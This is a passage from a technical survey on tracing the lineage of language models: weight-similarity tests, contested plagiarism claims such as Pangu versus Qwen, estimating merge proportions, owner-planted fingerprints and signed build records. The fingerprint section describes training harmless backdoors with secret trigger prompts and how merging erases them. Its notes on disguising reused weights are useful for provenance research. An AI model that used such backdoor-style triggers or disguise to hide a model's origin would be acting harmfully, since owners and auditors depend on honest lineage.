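Shang and colleagues describe this consistency as a necessary condition for descent, so failing the test counts against descent but passing doesn't prove it. The method also covers false claims of parentage, such as presenting a model's grandparent as its parent to gain credit. In their scenario, the parent model's owner gives the starting weights and sample inputs to a trusted authority, but an outside reviewer would seldom have those weights.

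In November 2026, Ogawa and colleagues introduced a method called TRACE that doesn't need any weights. It uses the log-likelihood a model assigns to given answers, a measure of how strongly it expects them. Fine-tuning on a task raises this number for that task's training examples, and later fine-tunes inherit part of the rise. If f is m's parent, m should therefore fit exactly one task better than f does. The main version of TRACE scores each possible parent by

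s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest changes from f to m across all the tasks, and δ_min is the lowest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone fine-tunes A on mathematics to get B, then fine-tunes B on translation to get D. D is 0.8 better than B on translation and equal on mathematics, so B scores 0.8 as D's parent. D is 0.8 better than A on translation and 0.5 better on mathematics, so A scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If D were B's parent, translation would fall by 0.8, so D scores −0.8 as B's parent. TRACE then chooses the tree with the highest total score.

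When Ogawa and colleagues tested this version with the actual training examples, it found the right parent 74.0% of the time. With similar examples the models hadn't seen, which are often all an outsider has, it was right 55.8% of the time. Always naming the original model would have been right 31.7% of the time. With unseen examples, it was right only 23.3% of the time for trees based on Llama 3.1 8B, worse than always naming the original.

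| Method | Access to the models | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| MoTHer | Weights of every model | A collection of related models |
| Witness Overlap | Weights of both models and a witness | All three from the same family |
| Shang and colleagues | Weights of both models | The parent's starting weights and sample inputs |
| TRACE | Log-likelihoods from every model | Known tasks with examples, and no missing models |

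TRACE requires every model to be present, which is hard to achieve on the Hub because publishers delete models or keep intermediate versions private. It also excludes merges.

### Disputes over reused weights

Yoon and colleagues used their spread test to argue that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture of experts, and they suggested that Huawei had copied parts of Qwen into several expert blocks and trained the result further. The two models' curves had correlations of 0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs, an average of 0.927. Across twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

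Yoon and colleagues also checked models with known parents. The curves barely changed after ordinary fine-tuning, and they remained similar when Alibaba turned one of its own models into a mixture of experts. These checks support the method, but pairs within the Qwen family scored anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, a range Yoon and colleagues attribute to shared training infrastructure and methods. If such models can reach 0.9 without sharing weights, 0.927 is weaker evidence of shared ancestry than it appears against the background range of 0.3 to 0.7. Pangu might have scored that high because Huawei trained it in a similar way to Qwen.

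The test also had no control for very long further training. Pangu's documentation reports training on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Yoon and colleagues cite the match as proof that their fingerprint survives this much training, but that reasoning assumes that Pangu descended from Qwen.

Zhang (2025) also reports that Huawei's published code contains a 2024 copyright notice from the Qwen team. This suggests that Huawei reused some code, which a developer can do without reusing any weights. Huawei's laboratory denied the allegation the day after it appeared, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder found that the original analysis had disappeared from GitHub but survived in a web archive. The correlation was a good reason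 to investigate, but it doesn't establish that Huawei used Qwen's weights.

The 2024 disputes over Reflection-70B and Llama3-V turned out worse for the publishers. But Bin Adil and Aamir give no similarity scores or controls for either, so these cases can't show how reliable any particular test is. Both investigations depended on someone with the right skills choosing to spend time on them.

A dispute in January 2026 shows that a high similarity score can be meaningless. Seok-hyun Ko, head of the South Korean company Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that his evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which scale the signal inside each layer. The accusation came just before the first elimination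 round of a government-backed project to build Korean models, according to Digital Today.

LayerNorm weights are mostly positive, so almost any two sets of them have a high cosine similarity. For example, (1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.96, although their highs and lows are unrelated. Subtracting the average, 1, from each weight leaves (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2), which have a cosine of 0.

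Sionic AI, the accuser's own company, then repeated the analysis with this correction in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. Solar and GLM had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 before centring and about 0.01 after. INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM, stayed at about 1.00 with GLM. Microsoft's independently developed Phi-3.5-MoE reached 0.99 with both Solar and GLM before centring and 0.02 after. Before centring, matching layers in Solar and GLM were also hardly more alike (0.95) than mismatched ones (0.94).

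According to Asia Business Daily, Upstage's chief executive called the original similarity a statistical illusion and objected that LayerNorm accounts for only about 0.0004% of the model. The main problem with the original analysis was that it didn't include a comparison with unrelated models. LayerNorm's small share of the model matters less, since the same kind of weights clearly identified INTELLECT-3. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the dispute ended within days, with a public apology and technical verification. Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm alone isn't enough to determine whether one model derives from another.

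In the Cursor, HUMAIN and Rakuten cases of 2026, the developers themselves confirmed which base model they had used, which is better evidence than the clues that prompted them to do so. Huxiu reported that Rakuten had replaced DeepSeek's licence file with its own, and that it added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright only after outsiders spotted the connection.

Huxiu's article also includes weaker claims. It says that the Indian company Sarvam AI built on DeepSeek despite claiming to train from scratch, but its evidence is a shared attention design and training method, both of which Sarvam could have used without DeepSeek's weights. Another Indian model, Alpie, was built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Huxiu treats that model as DeepSeek R1, although it also explains that it is a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's outputs. A weight test should link Alpie to Qwen and show no reuse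 of R1's weights.

### How much evidence an accusation needs

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match. Their tool reports a match only at an estimated probability of 0.90 or higher, and calls anything between 0.50 and 0.90 inconclusive. In a test on public models with documented parents, it ranked the right parent first in all 13 scored cases and produced no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. If those pairs were independent, the true rate of false matches could still be nearly 3%. At a rate of 1%, checking a model against 1,000 unrelated candidates would produce about ten false matches.

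The unrelated models used as controls should resemble the suspect in architecture and, if possible, in training. OpenLLaMA is a useful control for Llama, for instance. A reviewer also needs enough controls. Thakur and Khoury call two models related if their score is higher than that of every control. With seven controls, a suspect that was just another unrelated model would still have a one in eight chance of scoring highest, so the p-value can't be lower than that. The gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 makes coincidence look much less likely than one in eight, but calculating a smaller probability from the gap would require assumptions about how unrelated models vary.

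Comparing two models with unrelated controls can't rule out a common parent. If X and Y are both fine-tunes of Z, their weights will be very similar even if neither developer has seen the other's model. A reviewer with Z can subtract its weights from those of X and Y and compare the differences, called task vectors. If Y descends from X, its task vector should contain X's, whereas separate fine-tunes usually have little in common. Siblings trained on similar data are useful controls because their task vectors may overlap even though neither descends from the other. Bin Adil and Aamir left wrong parents from the same family out of their 107 negative pairs, so the tool's lack of errors on those pairs doesn't show how well it can tell a true parent from its relatives. When two candidates from one family score almost equally, the tool reports a tie.

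A formal error guarantee can also be easy to misread. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that narrows a list of candidate sources by removing models one at a time. With at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, the remaining models include every true source on the original list. This limits the risk of missing a true source, but it doesn't mean that each remaining model has a 95% chance of being one, so a place on the final list is not enough to support an accusation.

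A negative result also has limits, because deliberate disguise can defeat some of these tests. The tests also don't detect distillation. In Thakur and Khoury's small language-model test, distilled students scored 0.002, about the same as independently trained models. A low score is therefore evidence that Y doesn't reuse X's weights, but Y's developer may still have trained it on X's answers.

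## Identifying the parents of a merged model

If the model card of a suspected merge names only the base model, a similarity test will usually confirm that base. The test is much less useful for identifying which of the base's fine-tunes were merged, because one that wasn't used can look just as similar as one that was.

### Why uninvolved siblings score as high as parents

Developers nearly always merge fine-tunes of the same base model, so the merge, its parents and all their siblings are nearly identical. In *Who Built This Model?* (2026), models from the same series that didn't share a checkpoint had fingerprint scores of at most 0.930, while those built on the same base checkpoint scored at least 0.997. The scores separate these two groups perfectly, but parents, grandparents and uninvolved siblings all score between 0.997 and 1, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

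The candidate closest to a model may not be its parent. Developers often train several models from one parent with slightly different settings, and Horwitz and colleagues point out that these siblings can be closer to each other than to the parent.

Several research groups have tested their methods on the same merge, EvoLLM-JP-7B, whose three parents all descend from Mistral 7B. One of these methods, *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), uses pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". It records how the change shifts the model's attention, meaning how much each word draws on the others. It then checks whether the same sixty pairs produce similar shifts in two models. The table compares AttnDiff with six other methods.

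| Method | What it compares | Shisa-gamma | WizardMath | Abel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights, by plain cosine | 0.9992 | 0.9990 | 0.9989 |
| ICS | Features of the weights that resist reordering | 0.9992 | 0.9988 | 0.9988 |
| Logits | Scores for possible next words | 0.9933 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| REEF | Internal activity | 0.9635 | 0.9526 | 0.9374 |
| AttnDiff | Shifts in attention | 0.9726 | 0.9561 | 0.9996 |
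| LLMMap | Generated text | 0.7651 | 0.8343 | 0.8011 |
| ProFlingo | Answers to specially optimised prompts | 0.3000 | 0.4000 | 0.2800 |

Five of the seven methods scored all three parents above 0.93. But the table includes no Mistral fine-tunes from outside the merge, so it can't show whether these methods can distinguish the parents from other Mistral fine-tunes. Zhang and colleagues tested AttnDiff on 33 unrelated models, but they came from other families. The scores also don't show how much each parent contributed, since REEF ranks Abel last and AttnDiff ranks it first.

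Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used similar controls in *REEF*. Models derived from Llama 2 had an average similarity of 0.96 to it, compared with 0.24 for unrelated models such as Qwen, Baichuan and Mistral.

*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) repeated the EvoLLM test with a measure based on groups of units that become active together. The three parents scored 0.96, 0.84 and 0.96, again without an unused sibling for comparison. Each score is the highest of 4,096 correlations, because the method finds 64 groups in each model and compares every pair.

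Liu and colleagues also compared the chat version of Llama 2 with four siblings, models that descend from Llama 2 but are neither its parent nor its child. One of these, Chinese-LLaMA-2, scored 0.964 on their own measure and 0.998 on REEF's. On each measure, its score was higher than that of any of EvoLLM's real parents.

The right-hand side of AttnDiff's table covers FuseLLM, which started from Llama 2 and learned from the predictions of OpenLLaMA and MPT without taking their weights. AttnDiff gave these two models scores of 0.80 and 0.79, while plain cosine similarity gave them 0.02 and 0. Zhang and colleagues count the high scores as a success because their method is meant to find every source, but the low scores are correct for someone tracing weights.

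### Subtracting the base and solving for the proportions

An analyst can get much further by looking only at what fine-tuning changed. Bin Adil and Aamir built this into modelDNA in July 2026. Their method assumes that a merge M is a weighted sum of the base B and the candidate parents A and C:

M = bB + aA + cC, where b + a + c = 1.

Since b equals 1 − a − c, the base can be moved to the left-hand side:

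M − B = a(A − B) + c(C − B).

The terms in brackets are the candidates' task vectors. For a model with only two weights, let

B = (1.00, 2.00), A = (1.10, 2.00), C = (1.00, 2.08) and M = (1.06, 2.032).

Subtracting B's weights leaves (0.10, 0) for A, (0, 0.08) for C and (0.06, 0.032) for the merge. Only A changed the first weight and only C changed the second, so a = 0.06/0.10 = 0.6 and c = 0.032/0.08 = 0.4. These add up to 1, so B was not added to the merge separately.

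Real fine-tunes change many of the same weights, so modelDNA finds the proportions that minimize the total squared error. If the base is unavailable, it can subtract one of the candidates instead. Subtracting C from the other models in the example gives (0.06, −0.048) for M and (0.10, −0.08) for A, and the ratio is again 0.6.

Fitting the original weights without requiring the proportions to add up to 1 is unstable because the models are so alike. In the example, A and C have a cosine similarity of 0.9985, but their task vectors are at right angles. Without the requirement, −0.36B + 0.70A + 0.65C also reproduces M exactly, although these proportions make no sense as a recipe and add up to 0.99. A fit to hundreds of thousands of weights won't normally have a second exact answer, but very different proportions can fit almost equally well, so tiny errors determine which ones the fit returns.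 Bin Adil and Aamir report that fitting the weights this way produces noise.

Most merge methods meet the requirement. Task arithmetic meets it if the base model is counted as a parent, and SLERP nearly does when the parents' weights are close together. TIES and DARE treat each weight differently, so they fit the formula only on average.

The same proportions should hold for modelDNA's sample of the weights, so the tool needs to read only 100 to 300 MB of a seven-billion-parameter model, which takes about two minutes.

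Any mixture of a model's siblings will resemble it, so a good fit isn't enough to show that the model is a merge. modelDNA therefore measures the fraction of the best single candidate's error that a mixture removes. This gain is near 1 for an exact merge, about 0.4 for a merge fine-tuned afterwards, and about 0.25 for a sibling that isn't a merge. The tool labels a model a merge only if the gain is at least 0.30.

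Geometry may explain much of the sibling's gain, which Bin Adil and Aamir attribute to chance. Suppose three fine-tunes each moved a distance of 1 from their base, at right angles to one another. The squared distance between any two of them is 2, but the squared distance from one to the average of the other two is 1.5. Averaging therefore reduces the squared error by a quarter, even though the third model contains nothing from either of the others. The error falls because the average is closer to the base, and so to everything descended from it. Adding the base to the list of candidates should remove this false gain, since its squared distance from each fine-tune is only 1.

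### Three models with known histories

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on two merges with published recipes and a model descended from one of them.

NeuralPipe-7B-slerp combines two Mistral fine-tunes by SLERP, in proportions that change from layer to layer. Its recipe gives five values for the attention weights (0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), which mergekit spreads evenly over 32 layers. The MLP weights, which are the other large grids of numbers in each layer, use the opposite values (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0). Bin Adil and Aamir fitted each layer separately, and their estimates correlated with the recipe at 0.999 for attention, with no error above 0.048, and at 0.970 for the MLP. The only visible error in the MLP estimates was at the first layer, where the two parents are almost identical and no method could tell their shares apart.

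Fitting a single pair of proportions to the whole model was less informative. It gave 64.4% and 35.6%, although both curves in the recipe average exactly 50%, probably because layers where the parents differ more have more influence on the fit. The mixture removed 78% of the error left by the best single parent, so the tool correctly classified the model as a merge. It also detected that the small normalisation weights didn't follow the curves, since the recipe mixed those weights half and half throughout.

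Monarch-7B, a harder case, combines three members of the Beagle family by DARE-TIES, in published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The fit returned 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, with −0.01 for the base, so every parent's share was within 0.011 of the published value. But the tool labelled the result ambiguous because two of the parents' task vectors had a correlation of 0.987 and the mixture removed only 21.9% of the error, less than an ordinary sibling can remove.

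The proportions could be right despite the large error because DARE's random dropping and rescaling leave the average change the same. This recipe keeps 60% of changes, so the typical error in a single weight is about 82% of the original change. Over hundreds of thousands of weights, these errors largely cancel out in the estimated proportions, but the differences between the fit and the merge remain.

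The third model, AlphaMonarch-7B, descends from Monarch. When the candidates were Monarch and two decoys, the fit gave Monarch a share of 1.000 and each decoy roughly zero, and the tool reported a single parent. Bin Adil and Aamir describe adding decoys in only this one of the three cases. In the other two, the analyst already knew the parents, and the method recovered their proportions. Finding those parents among hundreds of similar fine-tunes would be much harder.

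### What the 15-model benchmark covers

modelDNA's benchmark mostly tests whether the tool can find a model's base. It contains 15 models from six families, including community fine-tunes, official chat versions and models with extensive further training. Bin Adil and Aamir took the correct answers from documents by the organisations behind the models, because the Hub's base-model field is what the tool is supposed to check.

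The tool compared each model with eight possible bases. It ranked the right base first in all 13 scored cases, with an estimated probability of at least 0.943. The highest probability for an unrelated pair was 0.660. This is inside the range of 0.50 to 0.90 that Bin Adil and Aamir treat as inconclusive, although they write that no pair fell there.

Only one of the scored models, AlphaMonarch, had a merge in its ancestry. The tool identified its family but didn't flag it as a likely merge, because the automatic scan looks for matches with two different families. Working merges nearly always combine models from one family, so the scan will miss most of them. To find these, a user has to suspect a merge, collect possible parents and run the separate decomposition tool.

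In the benchmark, the tool also misclassified some models whose parent it had identified correctly. Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b is a fine-tune, but it had changed so little that the tool classified it as a quantized copy. Bin Adil and Aamir left two difficult cases out of the main score. One was a copy quantized in a format the tool can't fully read. The tool still ranked the right parent first but gave no verdict. The other was SOLAR-10.7B, which has 48 layers where its source had 32, and the tool reported no match.

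The probabilities are less reliable than the rankings. They come from a formula fitted to artificial examples, and 13 real models are too few to check whether predictions reported at 95% are correct 95% of the time. Bin Adil and Aamir planned for 300 pairs and describe the perfect result as "no errors at this scale".

### When the fit goes wrong

The method can only divide a merge among the candidates it is given. If an analyst in the two-weight example didn't have C, the best fit would be 60% A and 40% base, which would look like a reasonable recipe. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave the tool AlphaMonarch's more distant ancestors but left out Monarch, it assigned 44% to a grandparent. The tool didn't call the result a merge because the gain was low, but someone who read only the proportions could have mistaken them for a recipe.

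Upload dates can shorten the list of possible parents a little. Horwitz and colleagues found that the parent was uploaded first in 99.73% of the parent–child pairs they observed, so an analyst can usually ignore models uploaded after the merge. But a popular base model may still have thousands of earlier fine-tunes, and some parents may be private models that aren't on the Hub.

Including every ancestor on the list creates another problem. Let M₁ be the average of A and C, or (1.05, 2.04). The merge M then equals both 0.6A + 0.4C and 0.8M₁ + 0.2A exactly. If A, C and M₁ are all on the list, the fit cannot distinguish between these two answers. The same ambiguity arises whenever different merge histories produce identical weights.

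Siblings with similar training cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose fine-tuning changed two weights by (0.10, 0) in A and by (0.10, 0.002) in its sibling A′. A merge with 60% of A and none of A′ differs from the base by (0.06, 0). If rounding moves the second weight by 0.001, the best fit becomes 10% A and 50% A′. Larger samples reduce the effect of random errors like this but can't separate siblings whose changes are identical. modelDNA warns the user when the correlation between two task vectors exceeds 0.95. An analyst could then report the pair's combined share, which is much more reliable than either share alone.

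Fine-tuning after a merge also weakens the evidence. Bin Adil and Aamir found a typical gain of 0.4 for such models, not far above the 0.25 they found for a sibling, and heavier training would presumably narrow the difference. Reordering the units within a layer would make the fit fail altogether, since it compares weights position by position.

modelDNA rejects passthrough merges because their layers no longer line up with those of their parents. A program could still match the copied layers one by one, but this one doesn't yet try. Methods based on internal activity can compare models of different depths, though the results are less specific. Liu and colleagues got 0.574 between SOLAR and Mistral 7B, and 0.582 between Mistral and Mistral-11B, another model with added layers. The 3-billion and 7-billion versions of Qwen2.5 scored nearly as high, at 0.537, so scores like these might indicate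 only that two models belong to the same family.

Mixtures of experts need a different approach because each expert may come from a different model. In *RouteMark*, He, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose identifying experts by how strongly the router favours each one on different kinds of input. They treat an expert as reused if its pattern closely matches that of only one expert in a reference model. They tested this on image models built from experts for tasks such as recognising cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. But the reference model must also be a mixture of experts with a router, so the method can't directly match an expert to the ordinary fine-tuned model it came from.

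### Fingerprints that owners plant before release

A model's owner can avoid searching for candidates by planting a fingerprint. The owner trains the model to give an unusual response to a secret prompt (technically, a harmless backdoor), then tries the prompt on suspected descendants. In an example from *MergePrint* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues, 2024), the model responds to "Decrypt message: r4tjqht4bno" with "Pikachu". Unlike modelDNA, this method works on models that outsiders can use only through an online service.

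Merging weakens a planted fingerprint along with everything else that fine-tuning added. Yamabe and colleagues allow for this during training. If W is the owner's model and B its base, they adjust W until even the diluted model

B + 0.1(W − B)

gives the chosen response. They could still detect the fingerprint when the marked model made up only 10% of a merge, whereas two older kinds of fingerprint had nearly disappeared at 50%. They also merged three models, two of which had different fingerprints. Both fingerprints worked, and when either marked model's share was only 10%, its response still appeared at least 93% of the time.

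Other planted fingerprints fade faster. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 1,024 fingerprints into Llama 3.1 8B and merged it with the official Instruct version. In *DNF*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a trigger that combines Shakespearean prose with particular word choices, and merged three fingerprinted models with other models of the same architecture. The table shows how often the fingerprints still worked after merging.

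| Test | 70% share | 50% share | 20% share | 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasery and colleagues, linear | 86.2% | 61.1% | 10.6% | 4.5% |
| Nasery and colleagues, SLERP | 86.1% | 61.2% | 10.2% | 3.5% |
| DNF on Mistral, task arithmetic | 100% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| DNF on Mistral, TIES | 100% | 99% | 22% | 4% |
| DNF on Llama 3, task arithmetic | 100% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| DNF on Llama 3, TIES | 93% | 97% | 62% | 8% |
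| DNF on Falcon 3, task arithmetic | 99% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| DNF on Falcon 3, TIES | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable because Nasery and colleagues counted how many of 1,024 separate fingerprints survived, while Xu and colleagues counted how many trigger prompts produced one fixed response. Still, DNF's fingerprint survived at lower shares under TIES than under task arithmetic, possibly because TIES keeps the largest changes. With task arithmetic, DNF's success rate in Llama 3 fell from 87% at a 50% share to 1% at a 40% share.

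How well a type of fingerprint survives merging also depends on the experiment. Yamabe and colleagues found that an older type called IF nearly vanished when the fingerprinted Llama 2 model made up half of the merge. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that merging Llama 2 with WizardMath rapidly erased IF. KinGuard's fingerprint, which the owner plants as a body of knowledge, kept working nearly 100% of the time. But Xu and colleagues found IF markedly more robust to merging than another older method when they planted it in Mistral using an adapter.

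*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports perfect detection at every merge ratio tested. However, these merges all combined Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-1.7B, a further-trained version of the same model. Each merge therefore contained only the owner's model and its descendant, which made detection much easier than it would be if the owner's model were a small share of a merge with someone else's fine-tune.

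An owner doesn't need every fingerprint to survive. Nasery and colleagues choose each expected response at random from three unlikely continuations, so an unmarked model has at most a one in three chance of matching it. If the owner tests N fingerprints, the probability that an unmarked model matches more than m of them is at most

exp[−(2/N)(m − N/3)²], for m above N/3.

When the fingerprinted model made up half of the linear merge, about 626 of its 1,024 fingerprints survived. The probability of that happening by chance is far below one in a trillion. At a 20% share, only about 109 survived, fewer than the 341 that the formula allows for by chance, so the formula doesn't support the owner's claim. The formula is very conservative, since most unmarked models gave the expected responses much less than 10% of the time. An owner with 109 matches could still make a case by showing that unmarked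 fine-tunes of the same base model match far fewer.

A strong fingerprint match is good evidence that the suspected model contains weights from the marked model. It doesn't show how large the marked model's share is, or whether it was a direct parent or a more distant ancestor. The absence of a match is weak evidence that the suspected model contains none of those weights, because later training, or a merge that included only a small share of them, may have removed the fingerprint.

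The owner also has to show that the fingerprint existed before the dispute. Otherwise, someone could search for a prompt that happens to produce a chosen response and claim to have planted the pair. Nasery and colleagues suggest deriving the responses from a secret key, which makes false claims impractical. They also assume that each fingerprint may work only once in public, because anyone running a disputed model can block a prompt after seeing it.

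Fingerprints can't identify parents whose owners didn't plant one. If a merge combines one marked model with three unmarked ones, the secret prompts can identify only the marked one, and an independent reviewer without those prompts can't identify any of the four this way. Owners also can't add a fingerprint to copies that other people have already downloaded, so merges made from those copies won't contain it.

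## Records made when a model is built

Whoever runs a merge knows its parent models, because the recipe must give their locations for the software to load them. A small text file is enough to record this information. Without a record, people can try to identify the parents later using fingerprints and weight comparisons, but they often only partly succeed.

### What a sufficient record contains

The most important entries are cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. With SHA-256, the usual kind, it has 64 characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. A record of one merge or fine-tune would need the following:

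| Entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Hash of every parent file | A repository's owner can replace the files and keep the name |
| Exact revision of each parent | An auditor may not know where to find the right file |
| Full recipe or training settings, with any random seed | Nobody can repeat the operation exactly |
| Software version and number format | Different defaults or rounding change the result |
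| Datasets used, with hashes | Nobody can trace private records or test questions |
| Changes to safety training | A parent with its refusals removed may pass for an ordinary fine-tune |
| Hash of the output | The record may describe a different file |

Such records would also show whether someone merged three models at once or in two steps, which the weights alone often can't.

Merge records are easier to check than fine-tuning records. A merge is a fixed calculation, so an auditor with the parent models and the recipe can repeat it. Repeating a fine-tune takes far more computation and may not give exactly the same weights, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding.

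### Hashes, signatures, bills of materials and attestations

Matching hashes show that two files are identical. They don't show who made the files or how.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved particular files. The signing format from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, lists every file in a model's folder with its hash, and the signature covers the whole list. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces a tool that checks a model against a signature and the signer's claimed identity. NVIDIA signs each version of its models in the OpenSSF format.

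A bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a product. By itself, it proves only that somebody wrote it. An attestation is a signed statement about an event, such as "this job read these two files and wrote this third one". How much it proves depends on who signed it and what they could observe.

If a publisher merges A with another model, D, describes the result as a fine-tune of A and signs the folder, the signature will still be valid, because checking it doesn't involve D. If the signed files include the model card, the signature also covers the false description. That has some value in a dispute, since the publisher can't easily claim that someone else altered the card. An attestation signed only by the publisher would have the same weakness, so outsiders need one signed by someone who had no part in making the model.

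### Lineage fields in CycloneDX and SPDX

CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for bills of materials, have places to record a model's parents. Version 1.7 of CycloneDX became Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), and SPDX is a Linux Foundation project.

CycloneDX has a "pedigree" section with a list of ancestors. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives the example of a text-to-speech model that lists its base model and links to the base model's own bill of materials, so a reader can follow the chain backwards. A separate section, "formulation", can hold the workflow, software versions, inputs and outputs, so a merge recipe would fit there.

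OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, recommends recording every transformation in a model's pedigree. It lists fine-tuning, quantization, format conversion, pruning and adapters as examples, but not merging. The ancestors field is a list, so it can still hold a merged model's parents.

The guide's pedigree example would be hard to audit. It names Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the parent without giving a revision, although the guide elsewhere identifies models by the exact version of their repository. The example's heading describes a fine-tune for coding, but the entry describes a version optimised for training software from the company Unsloth, so a reader couldn't tell which operation produced the model.

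SPDX's *RelationshipType* includes "ancestorOf", "descendantOf" and "trainedOn", as well as relationships that connect a build to its inputs, outputs and tools. A merge could therefore appear as a build with two models as inputs, mergekit as the tool and a third model as the output. But the conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* profile require only two licence relationships for each model, one for the declared licence and one for the licence that the record's author concluded applies, so a conforming record can leave out the parents. SPDX also has no similar pair of relationships that would let an auditor record both the parent a publisher declared and the one the evidence supports.

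According to Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, version 3.1 increases the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for testing in January and warned that some features might change. As of mid-October, SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) listed no final release.

### Recording training as it happens

A training service can independently record how a model was built. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that takes a user's model, dataset and settings and runs the training itself. It hashes the inputs and outputs, then signs a CycloneDX bill of materials and an attestation. Users can't run their own code on it, because that code could falsify the record during training.

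Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. The models were small, and hashing a 15 GB language model would take longer. The prototype handles only certain classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework. It also doesn't check data quality, so a poisoned dataset would get an accurate hash and a valid signature. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave linking separate records into a full lineage for future work.

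Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, had already designed such a chain. Each operation produces a signed attestation that includes the hashes of its inputs' attestations. For a merge of A and C into M with recipe R, a simplified version would be

t_M = Sign[H(A), H(C), H(R), H(M), H(t_A), H(t_C)],

where H is a hash and t is a model's attestation. If someone later rewrites A's attestation, its hash will no longer match the one inside M's. Atlas also publishes the attestations in a log that allows additions but not deletions, and runs the work inside protected hardware so that the cloud provider can't tamper with it. In preliminary tests that involved fine-tuning two models, this made training less than 8% slower.

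Spoczynski and colleagues consider publishers who misstate what they used, and expect the recorded chain to expose them. It can do this only for operations performed inside the system. If a publisher merges D into A outside the system and then submits the merged model as a starting model, the chain begins with that model and omits the merge.

### What 97,940 generated records contained

Most published models have no build-time record, so several tools try to write a bill of materials afterwards from the model's public page. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how much such a tool could find in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. They narrowed 2,942,466 model records from the Hugging Face Hub to the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, then ran a bill-of-materials generator from OWASP, a software-security foundation, on each one.

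The generator scores its own output out of 100. It gives up to 30 points for model-card information, up to 20 each for required fields, metadata and basic identification, and up to 10 for links to outside material. It then deducts a percentage if important fields are missing. The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7.

| Field | Records that had it |
|---|---|
| Format, serial number and other required fields | 100% |
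| Description of any kind | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.22% |
| Intended use; information about training | 0% |

The perfect result for required fields is weak evidence of what publishers disclose, because these fields hold items such as the format's name and version, which the generator can write itself. The generator may also have caused the zeros. It is hard to believe that none of 97,940 popular models had a card describing its intended use, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear. The licence and dataset figures are better evidence of what publishers disclose, although models with fewer downloads may be documented worse.

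Erfan and colleagues collected base-model information from the Hub, but their table of fields has no row for a base model or an ancestor, so the study does not show how many records name a parent model. Many of the 269 top-scoring records describe quantized or redistributed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen, and the parent is arguably the most useful thing to know about a copy.

A better generator could find more of what publishers wrote, but if a card omits D, a bill of materials based on the card will omit it too. Vandendriessche and colleagues make the same point about ALOHA, another generator for Hugging Face models, which has to assume that the uploaded files reflect how the model was trained. Bennet describes a tool that compares several sources and flags conflicts between them. It would catch a disagreement between a card and a recipe, but it wouldn't detect a parent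 missing from both.

Where a generator runs matters more than how well it reads public documentation. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) presents an SPDX generator that accepts plug-ins for different AI frameworks. A plug-in inside the merging software could record a parent model that the publisher never mentions publicly.

### Gaps, old models and hobbyists

If one model's record is missing, it can be impossible to trace that model's ancestors. After five rounds of two-parent merging, a model can descend from up to 32 original models. If each original model had an independent 90% chance of having a complete record, all 32 records would be complete only about 3% of the time.

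A partial record is still useful if it shows what is missing. Suppose model C's history is unknown, but the merge record contains C's hash. If someone later finds a backdoor in C, users can search for that hash to find every recorded descendant.

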